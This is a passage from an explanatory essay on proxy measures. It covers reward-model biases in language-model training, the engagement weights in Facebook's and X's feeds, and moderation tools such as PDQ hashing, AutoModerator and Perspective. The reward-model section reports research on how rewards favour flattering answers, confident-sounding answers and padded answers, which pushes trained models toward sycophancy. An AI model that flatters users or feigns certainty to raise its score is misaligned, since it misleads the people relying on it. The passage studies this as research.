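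The researchers then trained their own reward models on the same data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Closing it seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen. A developer who picks a base model for its price or speed is therefore also choosing some of the values in the reward.

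### Measured biases

Length was one of the first biases to attract attention. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Singhal and colleagues showing that annotators disproportionately choose longer answers. According to Lambert, early RLHF systems gave increasingly long answers, which brought marginal gains in preference rankings. Sharma and colleagues found that reward models often scored answers that agreed with the user above correct ones. More recent work lists more suspected biases, and the list in *BiasReducer* (2026) includes hedging, emojis and exclamation marks.

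A correlation between length and reward doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may be better. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one trait while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each, and asked three people to judge every pair. Across four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges, the model's choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

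The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly chose it too, so the figure overstates the models' bias. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer at close to the human rate of about 50%, while the general-purpose models chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

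Across all five traits, adding more of a trait correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. People mildly disliked the additions when nothing else about the answer improved. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary data, but adding jargon to an answer doesn't add expertise. When the reward models were retrained on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version loses, the rate of conflict fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

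In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers to hold correctness fixed. To test for length bias, they paired a wrong answer to a school math problem with either a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words, or a padded correct one, averaging 477. An unbiased reward model would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five models they tested did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually picked it when it was padded, so it was responding to length. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

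All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models favored the one without the hedge, which is the opposite of what a developer would want. Training a language model on such a reward encourages it to sound certain whether or not it is right.

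To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models gave the user's wrong answer the highest score 23.7% to 63.3% of the time. One recent model, from the Allen Institute for AI, favored the user's answer in 58.3% of cases when the user was wrong and 99.6% when the user was right. This suggests that the user's opinion affected the model's scores more than its ability to identify the correct answer did.

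The researchers reduced the biases related to length, hedging and option order by finding a direction in the network's internal activity that tracked each trait and subtracting it. This method failed for sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, and the network doesn't seem to store the good and bad uses of it separately.

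Repairs can also have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that suppressing length tends to push a language model toward other traits that raise its score, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. It also cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

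### Whether benchmark scores predict results

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs or small sets of answers whose ranking they already know. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations. In five of its six categories, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would give 25%. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and tests whether a model scores every right answer above the wrong ones without strongly favoring one right answer over another. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists other benchmarks for long documents, images and mathematics.

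The best model in the original results, from the Skywork series, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. It still led the ranking when Fein and colleagues tested it. In their sycophancy test, it gave the highest score to the user's wrong answer 30.8% of the time. So a model can lead the benchmark and still have a substantial bias that the benchmark doesn't measure.

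How well these scores predict practical results depends on the use. The simplest use is best-of-N, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it picked.

Benchmark scores were much less closely related to results when the reward models were used for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model that started with an average score of 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Poor reward models gave poor results. But among reward models suited to the language model, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on the preference data. Reward models built on a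 different base model did much worse, and some with top benchmark scores barely helped. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the recipe for a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

This is partly because best-of-N only chooses among answers that an ordinary language model has already written. Training changes the language model and can lead it toward unusual answers that score highly for bad reasons.

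Another problem is that training can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, as Razin and colleagues prove. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also needs them to be far enough apart. For example, a reward model might give gibberish a score of −1 and eight competent answers scores between 0.50 and 0.52, in the right order. If the language model never writes gibberish, its scores are nearly identical and provide little signal for training. In their theorem, the minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. A language model whose answers vary more in quality might learn quickly from the same reward model.

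Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right, for example whether answers given a 73% chance of winning win about 73% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that reward models with well-calibrated probabilities tend to be accurate on RewardBench 2, but the correlation is imperfect.

The ranking of two reward models can change during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares language models that act as judges, some specially trained to judge and some off the shelf. With judges that reason before giving a verdict, the language model trained with the specialized judge reached a peak rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the language model trained with the off-the-shelf judge. In a separate experiment, the most accurate version of a judge was not the best one to train with.

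Newer benchmarks try to predict training results better. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of answers that were both good in general, only one of which met a particular user's criteria. The best reward model picked the right answer 75.94% of the time. Across only six reward models, the benchmark's rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with training results. Ma and colleagues describe the benchmark as strongly correlated with results in practice, but a random ordering of six models would do at least as well as 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The benchmark did better than the two older ones in the comparison, but developers still have to train with each reward model to find out which produces the best language model.

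## Learned predictions combined by hand-set weights: social media feeds

A reward model scores an answer with a single number, and it is hard to tell how much of that number comes from accuracy and how much from flattery. Social media companies usually split the scoring in two. A learned model predicts what a user will do with a post, such as like it, reply to it or report it, and people at the company decide how much each action counts. The predictions are as hard to explain as any other neural network's output, but much of the company's judgment about what makes a good post is in a short list of weights.

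### The feed formula

The standard formula for a feed is

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

P(action) is the predicted probability that the user will take the action if the post appears in their feed, and w is the hand-set weight for that action. Actions that suggest the user is unhappy, such as muting the author, get negative weights. The system scores each candidate post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

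The prediction model learns from records of which posts people saw and what they did next. Users supply these labels by using the product, whereas annotators have to be paid for the comparisons used to train a reward model. The company can also check the predictions against what users do. If the model gives a thousand posts a 10% chance of a like, about a hundred of them should get one.

The weights can't be tested this way, because the records don't show whether a reply is worth two likes or twenty. A company can try different weights on different groups of users and compare how long each group stays, but that makes time spent its proxy. Which proxy it should choose depends on whether the target is the company's or the users'. The company wants people to come back and see advertisements, while users presumably want posts they are glad to have read.

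### Facebook's reaction weights

In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to its News Feed that became known as "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018) described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* as a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported that Facebook would favor what friends and family share and show less from publishers and brands.

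Facebook couldn't measure meaning, so it still had to count actions. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reported that the ranking formula counted each emoji reaction, such as "love", "sad", "wow" or "angry", as five likes. This weighting became public in 2021, when the former employee Frances Haugen released internal documents. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it shows that the post made a stronger impression.

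That argument sensibly considers how strongly people feel, but it ignores which emotion they feel. A Facebook employee asked whether the weighting would give News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. According to Nieman Lab, Facebook had promoted such posts for three years.

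Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were as active on Facebook as before. The weight had apparently not increased user activity, which was the company's own measure of success.

The Cato Institute objected to how newspapers reported this story. The fivefold weight applied to every reaction except the ordinary like, and people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on the feed overall. This is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger, but it does little to defend the weight. A feed ranks individual posts, and a post with a thousand angry reactions got the same boost as one with a thousand loving ones, however rare anger was elsewhere.

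The same documents describe another hand-set number that failed. When Facebook's systems judged a post to be bad, they could cut its score in half, which pushed most such posts far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. The rule was easy to understand, but whoever wrote it had apparently missed how large the scores could get. A sigmoid like the ones in Google's signals would have avoided this, because it never goes above 1.

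### Twitter's 2023 release

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter kept the weights outside the code because it adjusts them often, so it had to publish them separately. Narayanan considered the weights the most important part of the release and the first engagement formula that any major platform had made public.

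Twitter soon changed its published weights. Messing's (2023) *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* describes the first version, in which a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author then responded to was worth 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

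This has caused some confusion, because a reply was worth 27 retweets in the first version and 27 likes in the second. Measured in likes, its value fell from 54 to 27. A reply that the tweet's author responded to kept its weight of 75, according to Social Media Today. The site also lists a weight of 10 for opening a tweet's conversation and staying there for at least two minutes.

The model that made the predictions used thousands of inputs, including the tweet's text, its author's network and any engagement it had already received. Twitter didn't publish the trained model or its data, and Narayanan says it couldn't have done so without violating users' privacy. Readers could therefore see that replies counted heavily, but not which tweets the model would rate as likely to get replies. Twitter also held back the training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking tweets because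 it was concerned that people would use the code to evade detection.

Twitter's code contained a multiplier for paying subscribers. Messing reports that it could double the score of a subscriber's post among people who didn't follow them and quadruple it among those who did. Narayanan warns that this doesn't mean two to four times the audience. Doubling a post's score can move it from the middle of the feed to the top if the competing posts have similar scores, but it changes nothing if their scores are all ten times higher. Only Twitter could measure the effect, by running an experiment.

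### What X removed in January 2026 and what it kept

By 2026, Twitter had been renamed X and had rebuilt its ranker. The 2023 system had hundreds of hand-engineered features, according to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, and X says it removed every one of them from the new system. The new ranker feeds a candidate post and the user's history of likes, replies and other actions to a neural network based on Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI.

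The removal applied to the prediction model's inputs. X says in its documentation that it eliminated "most" heuristics, or rules of thumb, and describes several that remain. The system still combines the network's fifteen predictions in a weighted sum. One component then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Filters remove posts that are old, that the user has already seen, or that contain words the user has muted.

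The network's predictions for a post don't depend on the other candidates, which makes the system a little easier to reason about, although the network itself is no easier to interpret. The code that X released in May still contains the weighted sum, with 22 weighted actions, according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, whose author had assumed the sum was gone.

### The weights X published in August

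The code X released on August 13, 2026 was 10 to 15 times larger than the old code and included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company wanted to let users check whether it was holding back their posts. X also began offering users a file that lists any labels it has applied to their accounts or posts.

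Social Media Today reports the main weights, from a reading of the code by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
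| Reporting the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the same code, gives matching figures for likes, replies, copied links and reports. Outsiders still can't confirm that the live feed uses these numbers.

Suppose a user could see either of two posts. Post A is a pleasant photo that people like but rarely discuss. Post B is an argument. The model's predictions for this user, and the scores they lead to, are:

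| | Like (× 0.5) | Reply (× 5) | Report (× −234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 → 0.050 | 0.005 → 0.025 | 0.0001 → −0.023 | 0.052 |
| Post B | 0.04 → 0.020 | 0.03 → 0.150 | 0.0002 → −0.047 | 0.123 |

Post B scores much higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. If X cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, A would score 0.032 and B 0.003, so A would win with the same predictions. The two posts tie at a reply weight of about 2.1. An engineer can calculate this by hand without knowing how the network arrived at 0.03.

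### Probabilities, not counts

In X's feed formula, each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. A report has 468 times the weight of a like, with the opposite sign, and many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula doesn't subtract 234 points each time somebody reports a post, and that X's code now has a long comment about this mistake.

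If a hundred people report post B, its score for the next viewer changes only if the model now predicts that this viewer is more likely to report it. The reports could still have other effects, such as influencing the model's later training or alerting moderators.

The weights also reflect more than X's values. Blocking an author seems harsher than muting one, yet its weight is only about half as large. According to an explanation in the code, cited in the same walk-through, the weights also allow for how common each action is. Reports are so rare that the model might typically predict a probability of 0.0001, so even a weight of −234 takes only 0.023 off the score. A like with a probability of just under 5% would offset that. To learn how much X cares about reports, a reader needs both the weight and the typical size of the prediction, which comes from the network.

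This also makes the score very sensitive to errors about rare actions. If the model predicts a 0.0003 chance of a report instead of the true 0.0001, the error lowers the post's score by 0.047, which is more than a drop of nine percentage points in its chance of a like would. Comparisons across years are also rough because a different model now makes the predictions. A reply counted as much as 27 likes in the second 2023 list and counts as much as 10 in 2026.

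### Adjustments after the sum

Several more hand-set numbers come into play once X has the weighted sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists them. An author's first post in a feed keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and the share never falls below 25%. These figures fit the formula

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ,

where k is the number of earlier posts by the same author. Post B, with 0.123, would still beat post A as its author's third post, with 0.054, but would lose as the fourth, with 0.042.

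X cuts a post's score by 25% unless it is an original post, rather than a reply or repost, from an account the user follows. To help unknown authors a little, it can also lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed.

When a user and a post's author follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for the author's original posts, making it 20. For post B, this would raise the score from 0.123 to 0.573. X seems to want conversations between people who know each other, and someone there judged that a likely reply to a friend is better evidence of one than a likely reply to a stranger.

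So X's claim to have removed hand-engineered features is accurate but could easily mislead. Engineers no longer choose which features of a post the model uses, but they still decide which actions count, how much each one counts, and how strongly to favor variety and familiar accounts.

### What X amplifies and what its users value

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the older ranker favored posts that match what users say they care about. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, chosen to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal achievement, and installed a browser extension that collected two feeds, the algorithmic "For You" feed and the "Following" feed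 of posts from accounts they followed.

A language model fine-tuned on human judgments then rated which values each post expressed. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how much more or less likely a post from a followed account was to reach the For You feed if it expressed a given value. They call this amplification. For each participant, they ranked the 19 values by personal importance and by amplification, then compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

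Participants followed accounts whose posts matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. From those posts, the algorithm tended to pick the ones that matched less well, and the average correlation between amplification and participants' values was −0.150. It gave the largest boosts to posts about security, tradition and following rules, at the expense of posts about caring and dependability.

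The correlation for amplification was −0.229 among Democrats and −0.041 among Republicans. In a second, preregistered study (the researchers fixed the analysis in advance), it was −0.199 among Democrats and +0.037 among Republicans. The difference between the parties therefore looks reliable, but the evidence that the algorithm works against Republicans' values is weak.

To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected. Participants tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies did not follow this pattern, with correlations of −0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans. The researchers suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm learns from this to show them more such posts, which they then reply to as well.

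The explanation is plausible, given how heavily Twitter's formula weighted replies, but the evidence for this step is limited. Only about 65 of the 961 recorded actions by 149 people (6.8%) were replies, and the researchers note that nobody has yet tested the mechanism by experiment. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the paper in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper's data, likes and reposts, which went to posts people agreed with, were far more common than replies.

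A survey of values is an imperfect measure too. Someone who cares most about kindness may still want to read about crime in their city, and a post that expresses a person's values can be dull. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms (2025)* found that when users had their feeds reordered by values they picked, the new order was unrelated to the original, which it interprets as a sign that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. But even an excellent feed would probably differ a lot from one sorted by values alone, because its ranking would also depend on whether posts are new, funny or well written.

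### Predictions, weights or the choice of engagement

If X's feed serves people badly, the fault could lie in any part of the formula, and each possibility calls for a different repair.

Accurate predictions could still produce these results. Epstein and colleagues propose that the model correctly predicts which posts users will reply to, but that users reply to posts that provoke them. If so, a more accurate model would find even more of these posts. However, their data don't rule out prediction errors. Posts that were popular across the whole platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If the model relied too much on overall popularity, it would overestimate how much Democrats would like those posts. X could check this by comparing predicted with actual likes for each group.

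The weights are easier to blame because Facebook came close to testing their effect experimentally. When it changed the weight on one action, users saw less of the content that its own staff considered harmful. In the example above, X could put the photo ahead of the argument just by lowering its reply weight.

This remedy can only separate responses that a platform records as different actions. Facebook could stop rewarding angry reactions without changing the weight on love reactions because each had its own button. X has one button for all replies, so a lower weight on replies would also hurt posts that people answer with advice or congratulations. The extra weight for mutual follows is one way to reduce this problem. X could address it more directly by training a model to predict hostile replies separately, but the company would then depend on another learned classifier to decide what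 counts as hostile.

The broadest criticism is that no set of weights on engagement can produce a good feed, because people engage with things they don't want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users individual tweets and asked whether they wanted to be shown others like them (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Participants weren't told whether each tweet had been picked by the algorithm or came from a list of the latest tweets by accounts they followed. They did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked. Those tweets were also more hostile to the other political side and made readers feel worse about that side.

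Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. So the ranking may have met the company's goal but not the users'. If so, blaming a faulty proxy partly excuses the company, which may have been getting what it wanted.

The case against using engagement at all still seems overstated. Likes and reposts tracked people's values in the 2024 data, and the formula already includes some direct statements of what users want, such as pressing "not interested". In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds with a little effort. Narayanan was also glad that Twitter did not seem to count pausing over a tweet, since counting pauses would favor posts that people can't help staring at. X now counts them, at 0.004 points per predicted second according to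 *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

Companies can also ask users directly about posts. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms already train models to predict how users would answer a survey about a post, and that using these predictions in ranking can help retain users. The predicted survey answer adds one more probability to the ranking formula, with its own weight. People answer few surveys, so the model has much less data for predicting survey answers than for predicting likes.

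When the researchers built a feed from the tweets participants said they valued most, it had less anger and hostility toward the other side, but it may also have shown people more political content they already agreed with. Whether that feed is better depends on how much one minds seeing fewer opposing views, and the company would have to express its answer as another weight.

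## Rules and classifiers in content moderation

A moderation system usually has to decide whether a doubtful post stays up, whereas a feed can rank it a few places lower. A mistake in moderation either silences someone or leaves abuse up. Platforms use hand-built and learned proxies to make these decisions, often applying both to the same post.

### Lists of known images

Once a person has judged that a photo breaks the rules, a platform can block later copies automatically. It computes a hash of the photo, a short string of digits that identifies it, and adds the hash to a list. It then compares the hash of every new upload with those on the list. An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly alters the picture.

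Facebook released PDQ, an algorithm for matching similar images, in 2019. PDQ shrinks an image to a small gray version, measures how strongly 256 patterns of light and dark occur in it, and writes a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others. These 256 digits are the image's hash, and software compares two images by counting the positions at which their hashes differ. Unrelated images differ at about 128 positions, and PDQ's designers suggest treating a difference of 30 or less as a match.

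If each of the 256 bits in a PDQ hash were an independent coin toss, the number of bits that differ between two unrelated images would have a standard deviation of √(256 × ¼) = 8, and it would have to fall about 12 standard deviations below the average for the images to match by accident. Real images are less random than that. Two photos of an empty sky might get similar hashes, so PDQ also computes a quality score that identifies images too uniform to be useful.

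A higher limit catches more altered copies, but also more pictures that only look alike. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, which evaluates an older Microsoft system, describes false matches as the main difficulty when companies scan large amounts of data.

Companies can also share hashes without sharing the pictures, as Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains. This matters most for images of child sexual abuse, where hash matching is still standard. According to *Driving industry impact*, a survey by the Tech Coalition, 37 of the industry group's 57 members used PhotoDNA in 2025 and 13 used PDQ.

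Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has hashed, as Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026) points out. Companies increasingly use classifiers to look for new material. The number of Tech Coalition members with image classifiers rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025, though new members may account for some of the rise.

A mistaken entry on a list also causes a wrong decision each time a post matches it. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Meta, Facebook's owner, removed it 16 months later because it matched an image that a reviewer had wrongly put on a list. Meta removed other people's copies because of the same entry. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, 215 users appealed and 98% of those appeals succeeded, yet Meta left the cartoon on the list until the Board took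 up the case.

The technology had correctly matched the posts to the listed image. Meta had received about 210 successful appeals involving the same entry, but apparently had no process for using them to correct the list. It later began testing one, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

### Word filters and volunteers' rules

A word filter compares the text of a post with a list of forbidden words. Most filters also accept patterns, so that "id[i1]ot" matches both "idiot" and "id1ot". A filter that looks for "ass" anywhere in the text also catches "classic", unless its author limits the match to whole words.

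Reddit gives tools of this kind to the volunteers who moderate its communities, called subreddits. Moderators can write rules for a program named AutoModerator, which checks new posts and comments against them. Each rule has conditions and an action, and a moderator can change it in a minute. For example, a cooking subreddit might hold for review any comment that contains a listed insult and comes from an account less than a week old.

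Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 other moderators for *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019). According to MIT Technology Review's summary of the findings, *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), AutoModerator saved moderators time and spared them some upsetting material, but people still had to correct its mistakes. The researchers concluded that moderators needed audit tools to tune their rules.

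Anyone on the team can read the tool's rules, and a moderator can tell from a rule what it will match. But to find out how often those matches are harmless, someone has to look through the removed comments.

*The Gray Area* (2026) tests language models against past moderation decisions on Reddit. Bots still do enough of the moderation there that the paper separates their decisions from those made by people.

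Wikipedia's edit filters work in a similar way, but they run before an edit goes live. A filter might look for a new account deleting most of an article, then warn the editor or block the edit. Few people have permission to write these filters. *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on the system, counted 155 such people on the English Wikipedia and four on the Catalan one. The notes add that volunteers should use blocking filters seldom and only after thorough discussion, presumably because a badly written one can stop thousands of good edits.

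### Classifiers for toxicity and vandalism

Perspective, a classifier released in 2017 by Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how "toxic" a comment is. According to The Verge's *Google just made its troll-detecting software available to developers*, Jigsaw collected millions of comments from the web and used people's judgments of them as labels. A website sends Perspective a comment, gets back a score, and decides what score is too high.

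Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026, after almost ten years. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate tool like Perspective. Jigsaw is not offering help with the move, so websites that rely on Perspective have to find a replacement themselves. Any thresholds they have tuned for Perspective will probably be useless, since a score of 0.8 from another classifier may not mean the same thing.

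Wikipedia volunteers built ClueBot NG, a learned tool, and were testing it in 2010. It estimates the probability that an edit is vandalism and reverses the edit if the probability is high enough. It computes about 300 inputs, according to The Verge's *This machine kills trolls*. Some of these are learned, such as how often a given word appears in constructive edits. A neural network turns the inputs into one probability, and a few hand-written checks come last. For example, ClueBot NG leaves an edit alone if its author is on a list of trusted users.

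The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, runs a separate set of models that score edits. It ran them for years on a service called ORES before moving them to a newer one, Lift Wing. Wikimedia's *Help migrate WikiLoop* recommends a newer family of models, Revert Risk, as more precise. Editors use the scores to find suspicious edits in the list of recent changes, where colored markers show the model's confidence. They were still doing so in February 2026, when an outage disabled the feature, according to a bug report filed with Wikimedia (2026).

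A newer tool called Automoderator, unrelated to Reddit's similarly named program, goes further and reverses any edit whose Revert Risk score is above a threshold. Wikimedia lets each language's community choose that threshold. In May 2026, Italian Wikipedia was testing the tool in a mode that only records what it would have done (Wikimedia, *Automoderator logs twice per edit in log-only mode*, 2026). Volunteers can check this log for the classifier's mistakes before the tool reverses any edits.

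### How the errors differ

Word lists and classifiers tend to fail on different sentences. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases written to find where hate speech classifiers fail. The cases fall into 29 groups, each testing one thing, such as threats, slurs or misspellings. Eighteen groups contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants".

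The researchers tested two commercial products, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. For Perspective, they counted a case as classified hateful if it scored above 50% for "identity attack". The table gives the percentage of cases that each product classified correctly on five of the tests. The first column of figures was calculated rather than tested, and shows how a simple rule would do if it flagged every sentence containing a slur and nothing else.

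| Type of sentence | Slur rule | SiftNinja | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur used as an insult | 100 | 50.0 | 66.0 |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | 0 | 18.5 | 28.4 |
| Group called "scum" or similar | 0 | 10.0 | 98.6 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 100 | 100.0 | 84.1 |
| Rejection of hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 100 | 96.2 | 3.8 |

Perspective caught almost all abuse in ordinary words, which the slur rule misses entirely. But it also classified nearly every rejection of hate as hateful, and it was right about only 15.6% of sentences that quoted hateful language to condemn it. A word list makes the same mistake if the quoted words are on the list.

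SiftNinja's results look much like those of an incomplete slur list. It caught half of the slurs and very little else, and correctly classified only 9.0% of hateful cases, compared with 89.5% for Perspective. SiftNinja correctly classified 86.6% of harmless cases, compared with 48.2% for Perspective.

These figures are a poor guide to error rates on real posts, because the researchers chose harmless sentences that would be hard to classify. Perspective may also have changed in the six years since the test. But the test does clearly show the kind of mistake Perspective made. It had learned that certain words and phrases usually accompany hate, and it gave too little weight to surrounding words that reversed the meaning.

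Röttger and colleagues also trained two classifiers, using the same language model, BERT, but different collections of labeled tweets. On ordinary test data, the two scored 70.8 and 70.3, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer one. On HateCheck's neutral mentions of a group, such as "I live with two" followed by the group's name, the first was right 20.6% of the time and the second 58.7%. On a set of hateful and harmless sentences repeated with only the group's name changed, the first was right 34.9% of the time when the group was women and 69% to 74% for each of the other groups.

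Mistakes about identity probably come from the training examples. If most of the comments containing "gay" in a dataset are abusive, a classifier will tend to treat the word as a sign of abuse and penalize people who use it to describe themselves. Dialect can cause the same problem when annotators mistake a friendly phrase in an unfamiliar dialect for an insult. The classifier learns their mistake and applies it to everyone who speaks that way. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier research on annotator bias in hate speech data, but HateCheck has no tests for dialect, so it can't measure this effect.

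Evidence from real moderation decisions suggests that readable criteria can predict them fairly well. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trained two kinds of model, BERT and PAT, on the same Reddit data. BERT processes the whole comment, while PAT produces tables of scored expressions so that a person can see which phrases lead to removal in a given subreddit. BERT predicted moderators' decisions better, but PAT still performed reasonably well.

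PAT's tables are learned, so this compares readable proxies with unreadable ones and doesn't show how well moderators' own rules would have done. It does suggest that a fair amount of moderation depends on particular expressions. The same research found that moderators' real criteria often can't be worked out from a subreddit's published rules, so a filter that copied those rules word for word would miss part of what moderators want.

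People can also use rules to decide when to trust a classifier. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues study how people can identify the kinds of comment a classifier judges reliably and let it act alone only on those. For example, a moderator who has seen that Perspective caught all the direct threats in HateCheck might let it remove such threats, but send anything with quotation marks to a person.

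### Why most flags can be wrong

Most posts break no rules, and this makes even an accurate classifier produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 violations. A classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It finds 900 violations, but it also flags 1% of 999,000 posts, or 9,990 innocent ones. Its precision is

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%.

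The classifier is right about 99% of posts overall, but about eleven of every twelve posts it flags are innocent. To reach 90% precision while still finding 900 violations, it could make only 100 false flags, so its error rate on innocent posts would have to fall from 1% to 0.01%.

A rate of one violation in a thousand is realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that in the second quarter of 2026, nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21%.

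The classifier in the example would be poor at removing posts automatically but good at choosing which posts people should review. Moderators would read 10,890 posts instead of a million, and about one in twelve would be a violation instead of one in a thousand. By the same arithmetic, a word filter will mostly remove ordinary posts if 1% of them use a forbidden word innocently.

ClueBot NG catches about 55% of vandalism on Wikipedia if it may wrongly reverse 0.25% of good edits, and about 40% if the limit is 0.1%, according to the statistics on *User:ClueBot NG*. Its operators moved from the looser limit to the stricter one.

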